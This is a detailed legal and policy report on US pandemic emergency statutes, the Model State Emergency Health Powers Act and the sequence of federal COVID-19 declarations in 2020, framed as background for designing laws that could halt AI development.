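# US pandemic emergency statutes, their COVID-19 record and the design of AI emergency laws

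## What federal emergency health laws allowed before 2020

US federal emergency health statutes let officials spend money faster, set aside ordinary rules and bring in extra staff once one of them has declared an emergency. Congress wrote the main ones decades before COVID-19. Section 319 of the Public Health Service Act lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) determine that a public health emergency exists. The National Emergencies Act sets out how a president declares, renews and ends a national emergency. The Stafford Act is the federal disaster relief law, which presidents had used mainly after hurricanes, floods and fires. None of the three contains a general power to close businesses or keep people at home.

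The Constitution gives the president no general emergency powers, according to Elsea, Sykes and colleagues (2020) in *Emergency Authorities Under the National Emergencies Act*, a survey by attorneys at the Congressional Research Service. Presidents therefore have to get most such powers from Congress, which can grant them before or during a crisis. Granting them beforehand gives Congress time to attach conditions. Waiting delays the response and gives a president who lacks legal authority a strong reason to act anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021) recounts how Abraham Lincoln, with Congress out of session in the spring of 1861, blockaded Southern ports and enlarged the army and navy on his own authority. In July he told Congress that he had taken these steps "whether strictly legal or not" and trusted it to ratify them.

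An old objection to doing this is that an official who has a convenient power available will describe ordinary problems as emergencies in order to use it. Justice Robert Jackson warned in 1952, when the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills, that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies." In *One Emergency After Another*, Diamond (2026) uses this warning to argue that Congress and the courts should rein in President Trump's use of emergency powers.

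People who draft laws to halt AI development must also decide in advance what finding justifies a stop, who makes that finding and how the stop ends. The pandemic statutes interest them because officials used these powers nationwide for more than three years, leaving a long record of how well the drafting worked in practice.

### The parts of a standby statute

A standby power is one that a legislature enacts in advance but that takes effect only when an official makes a required finding or declaration. Any statute that grants one settles the following matters, either explicitly or by omission.

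- The trigger is the condition that must exist before anyone can use the power. It can be a measurable event, or it can be whatever an official judges to be an emergency.
- The declarer is the official who makes the finding, sometimes only after consulting someone or receiving a request.
- The powers released may sit in the same statute or in dozens of others that refer back to the declaration.
- Duration is the time that one declaration lasts.
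- Renewal is what the official must do to extend it. If the official can renew alone and without limit, a short duration forces a fresh decision but does not cap the emergency.
- Oversight covers the notices, reports and votes that let other branches of government follow what is happening.
- Termination rules determine who can end the emergency early, and in particular whether anyone other than the declarer can.
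- Liability and compensation rules determine whom an injured person can sue for harm done under the emergency powers, and who pays if the answer is nobody.

The trigger is the hardest of these to write. The Congressional Research Service identifies four aspects of an emergency: it is sudden and of unknown length, it threatens life or well-being, someone perceives it as an emergency, and it calls for immediate action. The constitutional scholar Edward Corwin thought that emergencies were by nature too irregular for government to handle "according to rule". If Corwin was right, a precise trigger will miss some real emergencies, and a trigger loose enough to catch them all leaves the judgment to the official who declares the emergency. The federal statutes mostly leave it to that official, but limit how long the declaration lasts and what kind of power it releases.

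### Federal and state powers over health

American states have a general authority, called the police power, to protect the health, safety and welfare of the people in them. The federal government has no such general authority and can act only under powers the Constitution grants it, such as those to regulate interstate and foreign commerce and to spend money. So in an epidemic, orders to close schools or restaurants normally come from governors and local health officers, while the federal government provides funding, relaxes its own rules and controls movement across national borders and between states.

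States also declare health emergencies under their own laws and do not have to wait for a federal declaration. Virginia, California and Texas all declared emergencies during the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009 and 2010, as the trade journal Domestic Preparedness reported. A federal declaration also does not displace state law. For example, a doctor licensed in Ohio still needs Michigan's permission to treat patients there during a federal health emergency.

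### Section 319 of the Public Health Service Act

Section 319 is codified at 42 U.S.C. 247d. It allows the Secretary to find either that a particular disease or disorder amounts to a public health emergency or that one "otherwise exists". The statute's examples of the second are significant outbreaks of infectious disease and bioterrorist attacks. The Secretary must first consult "such public health officials as may be necessary", which lets the Secretary decide whom to consult and how many.

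No law defines a public health emergency or sets a threshold of severity for one, as the think tank American Action Forum notes in *Public Health Emergencies in the United States*. ASPR, the HHS office in charge of preparedness and response, says in its *Public Health Emergency Declaration Q&As* that section 319(a) does not mention potential emergencies, but that the Secretary can act before an outbreak or a hurricane's landfall on needs that already exist. The Secretary does not need a request from a governor.

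A determination lasts 90 days unless the Secretary ends it sooner. The Secretary can renew it for 90 days at a time "on the basis of the same or additional facts", with no limit on the number of renewals. Within 48 hours of each determination or renewal, the Secretary must notify Congress in writing. Congress first enacted a section 319 on public health emergencies in 1983 and replaced it in 2000, but the U.S. Code notes show that it added the 90-day period and the notice requirement only in June 2002. The notice does not trigger a vote, so Congress would have to pass an ordinary law to overrule the Secretary.

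The determination mostly lets the Secretary spend money and relax administrative rules. The Secretary can make grants, sign contracts and pay for investigations into the cause, treatment or prevention of the disease. The Secretary can also use the Public Health Emergency Fund if Congress has put money into it. Since 2019 the Secretary has also been able to use the fund when there is "significant potential" for an emergency. The Secretary can extend deadlines for reports that HHS requires and waive the penalties for missing them. At the start of 2020 the Secretary could also let a governor reassign federally funded health workers to emergency work for 30 days at a time, if the workers volunteered.

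Other statutes add powers by referring back to section 319. ASPR's *A Public Health Emergency Declaration* lists looser rules for prescribing controlled substances by telemedicine, temporary hiring without the usual competition, and a different way of pricing certain drugs under Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people. These are useful in hospitals and health departments, but few people outside them would notice the changes.

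Several powers do not depend on a determination under section 319. According to ASPR's *Legal Authority of the Secretary*, the Secretary does not need one to establish isolation and quarantine, maintain the Strategic National Stockpile of medical supplies or send out the Public Health Service's uniformed corps. The federal quarantine provisions, sections 361 and 362 of the same Act, have their own conditions for use. Letting doctors use an unapproved drug or test requires a separate declaration. So does the liability shield in the PREP Act of 2005, which protects makers and users of emergency medical products. The Secretary can issue the PREP Act declaration before any emergency begins.

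This is the reverse of what one might design from scratch. The 90-day limit and the requirement to notify Congress apply to a finding that mainly lets HHS give aid and relax rules. They don't apply to the power to detain people or stop them from traveling, which lies outside section 319.

### The National Emergencies Act

Congress passed the *National Emergencies Act* (1976) to deal with emergencies that presidents had declared and never ended. In 1973 a Senate committee under Frank Church and Charles Mathias set out to study President Truman's 1950 Korean War declaration, which the government was still using to fight in Vietnam. The committee discovered that three other national emergencies were also in force. Franklin Roosevelt had declared one in 1933 to close the banks for a few days, and President Nixon had declared one in 1970 over a postal strike and another in 1971 over the balance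 of payments. Each of the four declarations had activated every standby power then in law, and the committee counted about 470 provisions that gave the executive extraordinary authority. The Congressional Research Service found little sign that members of Congress had known about the other three emergencies before 1973.

The Act sets out a procedure for using emergency powers found in other statutes. It grants the president no emergency powers of its own and does not define a national emergency. The president declares an emergency by proclamation, immediately sends the proclamation to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Under section 301, the president must also specify which legal provisions the administration will use, either in the proclamation or in a later executive order. Nobody may use the emergency powers until the president has done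 this. This requirement ended the older practice in which one proclamation activated all the emergency powers.

A national emergency lapses on each anniversary of its declaration unless the president has published a notice of continuation and sent it to Congress within the preceding 90 days. A House floor amendment added the one-year limit to the committee's bill in 1975. The president must also report to Congress on spending for each six-month period of the emergency. The emergency powers stop when the emergency ends, but actions already under way and rights and penalties that have already arisen survive.

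The original Act gave Congress a stronger check than reports. It let the two houses end an emergency through a concurrent resolution, which takes a simple majority in each and does not go to the president. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case, the Supreme Court held that such "legislative vetoes" were unconstitutional, because Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. In 1985 Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and a president who has just declared an emergency usually will. Ending an emergency against the president's wishes would therefore probably take two-thirds of each house, as Elsea and colleagues observe.

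The act still directs each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on whether the emergency should end. Under its fast track, a committee must report a termination resolution within 15 calendar days and the full house must vote within three more, unless that house decides otherwise. According to the Congressional Research Service's guide to the *National Emergencies Act*, Congress never met to consider such a vote under the six-month deadline before 2019. That year both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border. He vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him, so the check that remained after *Chadha* could force a public vote and veto but did not end the emergency.

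### The Stafford Act

The *Robert T. Stafford Disaster Relief and Emergency Assistance Act* (1974) works mainly through requests for help. It provides for two kinds of declaration, an "emergency" and a "major disaster", and the difference between them mattered a good deal in a disease outbreak.

An emergency is "any occasion or instance" for which the president determines that states need federal assistance to save lives, protect property and public health, or avert the threat of a catastrophe. That easily covers an epidemic. A major disaster is defined much more narrowly, as a natural catastrophe or a fire, flood or explosion from any cause. The president must also judge the damage severe enough to warrant the larger package of aid. The listed examples of natural catastrophes include hurricanes, earthquakes, snowstorms and drought, but not disease. One can argue that a pandemic is a natural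 catastrophe and that the examples only illustrate the term, but Elsea and colleagues indicate that no president appears to have relied on that reading before 2020.

Both kinds of declaration usually start with a request from a governor or the chief executive of a tribal government. The governor must find that the situation is beyond what the state and its localities can handle, and must already have activated the state's emergency plan. A governor seeking a major disaster declaration also lists the resources the state is committing and certifies that it will pay its share of the costs.

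As an exception, section 501(b) lets the president declare an emergency, but not a major disaster, without any request when the federal government has primary responsibility for responding. The emergency must involve a subject over which the United States has "exclusive or preeminent responsibility and authority" under the Constitution or federal law. The president must consult the governors of affected states but does not need their agreement. An attack on a federal building clearly qualifies, but a pandemic is harder to classify because states hold most of the powers to fight one, although the federal government controls the national border.

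The federal government pays at least 75 percent of eligible costs for essential assistance in a major disaster, and section 503 sets the same minimum for emergencies. Section 503 also limits aid for a single emergency to $5 million, but the president can exceed that by finding that lives or property remain at immediate risk, and must then report to Congress. The two declarations differ more in what they fund. An emergency declaration supports short-term protective work, while a major disaster declaration also opens other programs, including crisis counseling and grants to reduce future hazards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Stafford Act Disaster Assistance*, the aid comes from a Disaster Relief Fund that Congress fills through annual and supplemental appropriations, so this statute, unlike section 319, normally has money available.

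### How the three laws fit together

Each law can be used on its own, but some powers require two declarations. The most important of these before 2020 was section 1135 of the Social Security Act, which lets the Secretary waive rules in Medicare, Medicaid (the program for people with low incomes) and the Children's Health Insurance Program. The Secretary can use it only where a section 319 determination overlaps with a presidential declaration under the National Emergencies Act or the Stafford Act. A waiver can let a hospital get paid for care given in an unapproved building, for example, or by a doctor licensed in another state. ASPR stresses that waivers are not automatic, and the agency that runs Medicare usually reviews requests one at a time.

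Section 1135 also sets shorter time limits than the declarations that activate it. A waiver ends when the emergency does, or after 60 days if that comes first and the Secretary doesn't extend it. Waivers of penalties for medical privacy violations last only 72 hours after a hospital activates its disaster plan. Congress could evidently set a short limit on a particular power when it considered that power sensitive.

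The table compares the laws part by part. The counts of Code sections come from Elsea and colleagues, who searched the U.S. Code in July 2020 for provisions that each kind of declaration activates. A few of those provisions had been enacted only months earlier.

| Part | Section 319 | National Emergencies Act | Stafford Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A disease or disorder presents a public health emergency, or one otherwise exists | A national emergency, which the Act does not define | Emergency: any occasion on which states need federal help. Major disaster: a natural catastrophe, or a fire, flood or explosion |
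| Who declares | HHS Secretary, after consulting health officials | President | President, at the request of a governor or tribal chief executive; without a request only under section 501(b) |
| Powers released | Grants, contracts, waivers of HHS deadlines; 16 Code sections | The statutes that the president names, out of 117 Code sections | Federal money, staff and supplies; 95 Code sections |
| Duration | 90 days | One year | No fixed term |
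| Renewal | By the Secretary, without limit | By the president's yearly notice, without limit | Not necessary |
| Oversight | Written notice to Congress within 48 hours | Publication, spending reports, a duty to consider a vote every six months | State cost-sharing; a report to Congress when aid for one emergency exceeds $5 million |
| Termination | Secretary's declaration, or expiry | President's proclamation, joint resolution, or expiry | No special procedure for Congress |
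| Liability and compensation | No general shield for firms; for 90 days, certain volunteer health workers answer only to the law of the state where they serve | No provision | No general shield for firms; a similar rule for volunteer health workers |

The Code counts show how much each declaration can reach, but they are a poor measure of strength. Most of the 117 national emergency provisions have nothing to do with health, and some concern matters as narrow as staffing limits at the agency that runs the military draft. The count also depends on the criteria used. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, used wider criteria and counted 136 national emergency statutes.

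None of the three laws protects a business from liability for following an emergency order or compensates it for money it loses by doing so. Congress dealt with liability separately, and only for medical products.

### Uses before 2020

The H1N1 influenza pandemic was the closest precedent for COVID-19. HHS made a section 319 determination in April 2009, within weeks of the first confirmed American cases and long before anyone knew how dangerous the virus was. It could act that quickly because the statute's trigger was vague and a single official made the decision. President Obama declared a national emergency only in October, when hospitals expected a surge of patients and wanted section 1135 waivers. The six-month gap did little harm because few hospitals had needed the waivers before then, but it shows that requiring two declarations can keep a power unavailable until officials have a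 specific use for it. H1N1 turned out to be milder than many had feared, and the federal emergency ended in 2010 without a dispute over renewal.

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act to stop emergencies from running on for decades, but renewal became routine. President Carter declared an emergency in November 1979 to freeze Iranian government property, and the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) records its latest continuation in November 2025. Elsea and colleagues counted 36 national emergencies in effect as of July 2020. Most of these declarations support economic sanctions, which a government may have good reasons to keep on a hostile state for a long time. They are therefore weak evidence that a president would hold on to health powers in the same way, but better evidence of how little effort it takes a president to publish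 the annual notice that continues an emergency.

The opioid emergency is a better example of how renewal works in a health case. In October 2017 HHS determined under section 319 that the epidemic of opioid overdoses was a public health emergency. The statute allowed this finding even though deaths had been climbing for nearly two decades. The Public Health Emergency Fund held almost no money at the time, so the declaration brought attention and some administrative flexibility but little new spending. Overdoses were still widespread after 90 days and after a year, so HHS could base each renewal on the same facts as the one before. The opioid emergency was still in force in January 2020, when HHS made its first determination about the new coronavirus.

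## The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act, 2001 to 2019

The federal declarations do not give anyone a general power to close a business or vaccinate the public, so officials had to look to state law for those powers. In 2001 much of that law was old. Gostin (2002), in *The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act*, described state disease statutes as layers that legislatures had added through the twentieth century, one disease at a time. When drug-resistant tuberculosis spread through large cities in the 1990s, for example, many statutes did not let officials watch patients take their medicine. Lawrence Gostin, a law professor at Georgetown University, led the drafting of a replacement, a model act that had no legal force unless a state chose to pass it, either whole or with edits.

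### Drafting after the anthrax attacks

On October 4, 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, doctors diagnosed inhalational anthrax in a Florida man. Someone had mailed the spores, and five people died. Within days the general counsel of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked the Center for Law and the Public's Health, which Gostin directed at Georgetown and Johns Hopkins, to draft a law. The Center posted a first version on October 23 and a revised one on December 21.

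The Center could write the act in three weeks because much of the thinking had already been done. HHS (2001) announced on October 30 that the CDC had led the process "over the past six months", and Gostin was already writing a slower, more general public health law for a consortium of states. Blevins (2002), in *The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act*, a critique from the right, took this history as proof of a "long-standing agenda". A more ordinary explanation is that people writing an emergency law in a hurry will use whatever drafts they have. The Center also copied heavily from existing statutes. According to its notes, the power to close facilities came from Georgia law, and the declaration clause from Colorado law and section 319 of the Public Health Service Act. Gostin thought that borrowing would keep radical new powers out and help the act win support.

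On December 5, state legislators from nearly a dozen states went through the proposal line by line and called it "bad" legislation, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Lawmakers Not Keen on Model Public Health Law* (2001). A Kansas senator objected to taking property without compensation and vaccinating people against their will. But the legislators were happy to use the draft as a checklist, and Gostin said that was fine.

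The December draft made real concessions. The table draws on Blevins, Gostin's article, and his covering letter listing the main changes, *Model State Emergency Health Powers Act Transmittal Letter* (2002).

| Subject | October 23 draft | December 21 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Causes that count as an emergency | Loose enough that advocates feared its use against people with HIV/AIDS | Bioterrorism, or a novel, previously controlled or eradicated agent or toxin; states can add natural, chemical and nuclear disasters |
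| Override by the legislature | Two-thirds vote, after 60 days | Simple majority |
| Refusing vaccination, testing or treatment | A crime | Grounds for isolation or quarantine |
| Goods that officials can ration | Included firearms, explosives and alcohol by name | Food, fuel, clothing and "other commodities" |

Blevins dismissed some of the changes as cosmetic, pointing out that "other commodities" could still include guns. *The Proposed Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* (Lagay, 2004) still gave the December text, the second draft, as the most recent.

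### Declaring and ending an emergency

The December text, which the Center for Law and the Public's Health issued as *The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* (2001), defines a public health emergency by its cause and the harm it threatens. The illness must be believed to come from bioterrorism or from an agent that is new or was previously controlled or eradicated. It must also pose a "high probability" of a "large number" of deaths, a large number of serious or lasting disabilities, or widespread exposure to an agent that carries a significant risk of grave future harm to many people.

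The model act's definition of a public health emergency requires much more than section 319, which doesn't define the term. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) nevertheless complained, in its *Q&A On the Model State Emergency Health Powers Act*, that the definition "sweeps in HIV, AIDS, and other diseases" that do not justify quarantine. Gostin replied that the revised wording "virtually excludes" HIV and influenza, because neither is novel or previously controlled. He seems right about HIV. The wording also excludes seasonal influenza, but a governor could easily call a new pandemic strain novel, and probably should be able to.

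The revision did less to address severity. Blevins had noticed that the October draft did not define a "significant number" of people. The December draft does not define a "large number" or specify who must hold the belief about the cause. Gostin answered that the conditions were demanding and that the drafters had turned down senior federal and state officials who wanted a lower threshold. Even so, the governor decides in practice how many deaths count as a large number.

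The governor declares the emergency by executive order, which must describe the nature of the emergency, the conditions that caused it, the area it covers and the agency in charge. The governor must consult the public health authority first, except when the situation "calls for prompt and timely action", an exception that covers most emergencies. A declaration lets the governor suspend procedural rules that would hinder the response, reassign state staff and call up the National Guard. The declaration lapses after 30 days, but the governor can renew it under the same standards for 30 days at a time, any number of times.

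Critics focused on this part. The Association of American Physicians and Surgeons, a libertarian doctors' group, said the act "turns governors into dictators", and the law professor Jonathan Turley (2002) compared it to "one-man rule". Gostin pointed to three checks: the criteria for a declaration, the legislature's power to end it, and the courts.

The legislature's check is weaker than Gostin made it sound. A majority of both chambers can end the emergency, but only "upon finding" that the illness does not pose, or no longer poses, the dangers in the Act's definition of an emergency. Legislators who thought the disease was dangerous but the governor's orders were excessive could not honestly make that finding. The Constitution Party's *State Model Emergency Health Powers Act Resolution* (2002) called this condition "extremely limiting", and the party was right on this point. A vote to end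 the emergency overrides any renewal by the governor, but the clause does not bar the governor from declaring a new emergency.

The Center's text also contains a plain drafting error, allowing the legislature to act "after sixty (60) days at any time from the date of original declaration". Another copy of the *Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* (2001) with the same date omits the sixty days, which matches Gostin's account of what the drafters intended. The phrase is probably left over from the October draft. In August 2002, *A Model for Medical Tyranny* (2002), published by the libertarian foundation FEE, still warned that legislatures could not intervene for 60 days. A state that copied the wrong file could have enacted a two-month bar that the drafters had meant to delete.

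The ACLU objected that a governor could declare an emergency without judicial oversight. Gostin replied that judges could stop a governor who broke the act's standards. Judges could do so under a state's general law, but the act itself provides no procedure for challenging a declaration and no deadline for ruling on a challenge.

### Closing and taking property

The act defines the public health authority as the state health department, local health agencies and anyone they authorize. During a declared emergency, the authority can close or evacuate any facility if it has "reasonable cause to believe that it may endanger the public health". It can also take immediate possession of buildings, fuel, food and medicines, ration goods in short supply and control movement into and out of threatened areas. It can require a hospital to provide services as a condition of keeping its license.

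The closure clause best fits cases like Gostin's example of dangerous property, a rug contaminated with anthrax or smallpox. An official can inspect one building and decide whether there is reasonable cause. It is less clear whether the clause would let an official close every restaurant in a state, as governors did in 2020, on the theory that any crowded room spreads disease.

Most of the act's strongest powers are available only after a declaration, as Gostin described, but section 302 does not depend on one. When the authority reasonably suspects danger, the section directs it to close or evacuate a facility "for examination purposes" and to destroy materials. A legislature that monitored only declarations would therefore miss some uses of coercive power, as it would under the federal quarantine provisions.

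The state pays compensation when it takes property for its own use, such as a private infirmary that it turns into an isolation ward. It pays nothing for property it closes, evacuates, decontaminates or destroys with reasonable cause. Gostin defended the distinction as settled constitutional law, under which governments pay for property they take but not for stopping a nuisance. He added that paying for every closure would discourage officials from ordering necessary ones.

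That is a serious argument, but it means owners bear the cost of officials' honest mistakes. A business gets nothing if officials had reasonable cause, even if its building turns out to be clean. The act also departs from ordinary takings law in one place, by capping compensation for medical supplies at what they cost to produce. The ACLU called the compensation inadequate and businesses lobbied for market value, but the December text did not grant it for medical supplies.

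### Testing, vaccination and quarantine

The authority can test, vaccinate and treat people during an emergency, unless the procedure is reasonably likely to cause them serious harm. It can isolate or quarantine anyone who refuses. Isolation is for people believed to be infected, and quarantine is for people who may have been exposed but show no symptoms.

Gostin insisted that the act "does not permit" officials to vaccinate, test or treat anyone against their will, and that confinement is the most they can impose. Blevins told her audience that patients could not refuse. The text supports Gostin, though people facing weeks of confinement may not feel they have much choice. Blevins's claims about doctors have more support in the text. The authority can require doctors to help with vaccination and treatment as a condition of their licenses. The act mentions patients who refuse for reasons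 of conscience but makes no such allowance for doctors.

Gostin overstated one of the concessions when he wrote that the revision removed criminal penalties for disobeying orders on vaccination, treatment or isolation. In his covering letter, he correctly listed only vaccination, testing and treatment. Under section 604, breaking the rules of isolation or quarantine is still a misdemeanor. A person can therefore refuse a vaccine without committing a crime, but if officials then confine them to a house, leaving it is a crime.

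The procedure for confinement runs as follows:

- If waiting would significantly jeopardize efforts to stop the disease from spreading, officials can confine a person or a group at once by written directive.
- They must ask a court to approve continued confinement within 10 days.
- The court must hold a hearing within five days of that petition, though in extraordinary circumstances it can postpone the hearing for up to 10 days.
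- The court approves if a preponderance of the evidence shows that confinement is reasonably necessary to prevent or limit transmission. Its order lasts up to 30 days, and officials can ask for more periods of the same length.

A confined person might therefore wait 15 days for this hearing, or 25 with a postponement. But anyone confined can apply for release sooner, and the court then has 48 hours to decide whether officials must justify the confinement. If they must, a hearing follows within another 24 hours. The person stays confined in the meantime. The state pays for a lawyer, and officials must use the least restrictive means that will work, which can mean confinement at home. They must also provide food, medical care and a way to communicate.

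The ACLU's charge that the act lacked "modern due process procedures for quarantine" is hard to reconcile with these provisions. But Gostin overstated the protections when he wrote that they follow "the most stringent requirements set by the Supreme Court". The act requires only a preponderance of the evidence, the ordinary standard in civil lawsuits, which means that something is more likely than not. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Court required a higher standard, clear and convincing evidence, before a state could commit someone to a mental hospital.

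### Immunity for officials and private parties

Section 804 limits who can be sued for deaths, injuries and property damage. The state and its local governments are fully immune when the harm results from complying, or trying to comply, with the act. The governor, the health authority and other officials have the same protection "except in cases of gross negligence or willful misconduct". Gross negligence is carelessness far worse than an ordinary failure to take reasonable care. So a patient injured by a health officer's ordinary negligence cannot recover damages from the officer or the state. If the negligence is gross, the patient can sue the officer but not the state.

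The private immunities are narrower. A firm is protected when it performs a state contract under the state's direction or gives assistance or advice at the state's request, again except in cases of gross negligence or willful misconduct. People who lend their premises as shelter without payment are not liable for negligence. None of these immunities clearly covers a business that obeys an order to close and is then sued by a customer for failing to deliver.

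The private immunities also exclude anyone whose act or omission helped cause the emergency and who would otherwise be liable for it. If a legislature copied this clause into an AI statute, the immunities would not cover the developer whose system set off the emergency, and that developer would be the company most likely to receive a halt order.

Gostin argued for immunity on the grounds that officials and health workers should not have to fear "unwarranted liability" while responding to a serious threat. Kenneth Wing, a health law professor at Seattle University, complained in *Northwest Public Health* (2002) that the act protected officials who exceeded their powers. The wording partly supports his complaint, since it covers attempts to comply as well as compliance. The exception for gross negligence allows lawsuits over the worst cases, but the act does not compensate people harmed by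 ordinary mistakes.

### Whether states needed the act

Some critics doubted that states should pass such a law. George Annas of Boston University argued that bioterrorism was inherently a federal matter, and that the public could be protected without giving up civil liberties. Health law teachers in the Boston area wrote to Gostin's Center comparing the draft to "the old soviet model of public health", with plenty of power and no standards for using it. Wing reviewed how officials, doctors and ordinary people had behaved in the fall of 2001 and could not see what the act would have improved. He wanted more money for health departments, better training and better communication between agencies.

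Gostin agreed that services might matter more than compulsion and that most people would cooperate, but he held that some would not and that the state needs a way to stop a contagious person from infecting others. On federalism, he answered that state and local agencies would probably detect an outbreak first and would have work to do whoever was in charge. These replies are reasonable, but they justify some power to quarantine, which states already had, more than they justify the whole package. The anthrax attacks could not settle the question, because inhalational anthrax does not spread from person to person and nobody had to quarantine a city.

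Wing also objected that a statute written with the last emergency in mind could limit a governor's power in the next one. He argued that governors in most states have some inherent power to act in an emergency, and that courts read that power most narrowly where a legislature has spelled out what the governor can do. The Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The act has a saving clause for other laws that give governors more power, but it does not mention unwritten powers. In *MSEHPA review*, a white paper from Louisiana State University, Richards and Rathbun (2003) similarly warned that the act could undermine existing emergency laws, and recommended reforming those laws piece by piece.

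Critics also objected on privacy grounds. Doctors would have to report within 24 hours any illness that might cause an emergency, with the patient's name, address, race and occupation, even if the governor had not declared an emergency. Wing wrote, wrongly, that the act had no confidentiality provisions. Section 607 restricts access to health information and its disclosure, but it appears among the powers for declared emergencies, and it is not clear that it protects reports filed before a declaration.

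### Adoption by the states

Published counts of the states that adopted the act vary with the date and the definition of adoption. In remarks that the Heritage Foundation published in June 2002, Blevins cited figures from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative association of state legislators. The council had found that versions of the act had been introduced in 24 states and passed in three: New Mexico, South Dakota and Utah. Idaho, Washington, Wisconsin and Wyoming had defeated or shelved theirs.

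Gostin counted bills in 36 states and the District of Columbia as of October 1, 2002. He listed 20 states, plus the District, that had enacted a version or were expected to soon. Later in the article he described all 20 states as having passed bills, so the figure is best treated as an upper limit on state enactments by that date. His list includes Wisconsin, where supporters may have revived the proposal after it failed earlier.

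Neither count separates states that enacted most of the act from states that took a few provisions. Gostin described the legislation in the 20 states as "influenced by the Model Act", which could mean a single new paragraph on quarantine. The counts show that the act set the agenda in state legislatures, but not that 20 governors had the powers in the December text.

Hawaii is an example of the looser kind of borrowing. State senator David Matsuura told the December 2001 meeting that enacting the whole act would get legislators "blasted", so he had used it as a checklist and drafted two bills. One updated an 1869 quarantine law. The other dealt with cooperation between state agencies during outbreaks and gave health workers some legal immunity for care provided in a crisis. As the Pew Charitable Trusts described them, neither bill included the act's broad powers to take over property.

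One of the model act's harsher provisions makes helping with vaccination and treatment a condition of a doctor's license. Maryland's bill took up this provision. Blevins reported that the draft let the state's health secretary ask a licensing board to discipline practitioners who disobeyed an order, and that it added fines of up to $10,000 for each offense.

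## How federal declarations were layered from January to April 2020

Between January 31 and March 13, 2020, HHS Secretary Alex Azar signed three federal emergency declarations about COVID-19 and President Trump signed two. The declarations released money, relaxed rules and limited lawsuits, but none of the five closed a business or confined anyone. At least one power that hospitals wanted did not become available until March 13.

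### Five declarations in six weeks

The first declaration was a one-sentence determination under section 319, in which Azar (2020) cited confirmed cases and found that a public health emergency "exists and has existed since January 27, 2020, nationwide." He gave no reason for the earlier date.

Four days later Azar made a second finding, under section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which governs the emergency use of unapproved medical products. HHS's *Determination of Public Health Emergency* (2020) resembles the first finding but applies a different test. The emergency must affect, or have a significant potential to affect, national security or the health and security of US citizens living abroad. Since Congress amended the law in 2013, this finding has not required a section 319 determination, so Azar could have made it without the January determination.

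His third finding supported the PREP Act declaration, dated March 10. HHS's *Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act for Medical Countermeasures* (2020) describes that finding as "separate and apart" from the January determination, although both concern the same outbreak.

On March 13 Trump declared two emergencies. The first, Proclamation 9994 (Federal Register, 2020), was under the National Emergencies Act and invoked only one power, the section 1135 waivers of Medicare and Medicaid rules. The second, in his *Letter to Federal Agencies on an Emergency Determination* (2020), was a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act. Such a declaration had no precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Stafford Act Emergency Declaration for COVID-19* (2020). The Service's *Presidential Declarations of Emergency for COVID-19* adds that using both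 laws nationally for the same threat at the same time also appears to have been new.

Trump relied on section 501(b), the exception for emergencies that are primarily a federal responsibility. He argued that a pandemic of foreign origin qualified, and cited federal authority over quarantine, borders and interstate commerce. Thirty-two states had already declared their own emergencies. The declaration let the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) help pay for protective measures. Trump also invited governors to request major disaster declarations.

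| Signed | By | Declaration | What it released | Backdated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Azar | Section 319 determination | HHS grants, contracts and administrative flexibility; half of the condition for section 1135 waivers | Yes, 4 days, to January 27 |
| February 4 | Azar | Section 564 determination and declaration | Emergency use authorization of diagnostic tests | No |
| March 10, published March 17 | Azar | PREP Act declaration | Immunity from most lawsuits over covered countermeasures | Yes, 35 days, to February 4 |
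| March 13 | Trump | National Emergencies Act proclamation | The other half of the condition for section 1135 waivers | Yes, 12 days, to March 1 |
| March 13 | Trump | Stafford Act emergency | FEMA aid for emergency protective measures | No earlier date in the letter |

Some of these declarations needed additions within weeks. The February 4 declaration covered only diagnostic tests, so Azar made another for drugs and biological products, which HHS published on April 1 as an *Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2020). Trump also had to name any further statutes before using them under Proclamation 9994. Elsea and colleagues list a March 27 order that let the administration call up military reservists and an April 18 order that let it postpone certain customs payments.

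### How long hospitals waited for Medicare waivers

Medicare normally pays for a stay in a skilled nursing facility only if the patient has first spent three days in a hospital. During an epidemic, this rule can keep patients in hospital beds that sicker people need. The Secretary can waive this and other rules under section 1135 once both declarations are in force.

Azar met the first half of that condition on January 31. On March 11 the American Hospital Association (2020) wrote to Vice President Pence that the flexibility this gave hospitals was "inadequate under current circumstances." It asked for a presidential declaration so that Azar could waive the three-day rule and let Medicare pay for care by professionals licensed in another state. It also wanted him to lift the 25-bed and 96-hour stay limits on critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. National associations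 of doctors and nurses joined the request the next day, and Trump signed the declaration on March 13.

Hospitals therefore got the second declaration 42 days after the first, but only two days after this request. Almost all of the delay was due to the president's decision about when to act. Either of the two declarations Trump signed would have satisfied section 1135, and he could legally have signed one on January 31. The statute contributed to the delay because it required his signature. If it had required only the Secretary's determination, Azar could have started issuing waivers in early February.

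Congress had already removed the second requirement for one kind of waiver. A law of March 6 let the Secretary relax Medicare's limits on telehealth, which often required patients to travel to an approved site for a video appointment. The Secretary needed only the January determination to do this. The U.S. Code's *Authority to waive requirements during national emergencies* still contains this exception and one that Congress later added for ambulance services. Both apply only to the emergency that Azar declared on January 31, 2020, and its renewals. In a new pandemic, a Secretary would again need a presidential declaration for every section 1135 waiver, unless Congress passed another exception.

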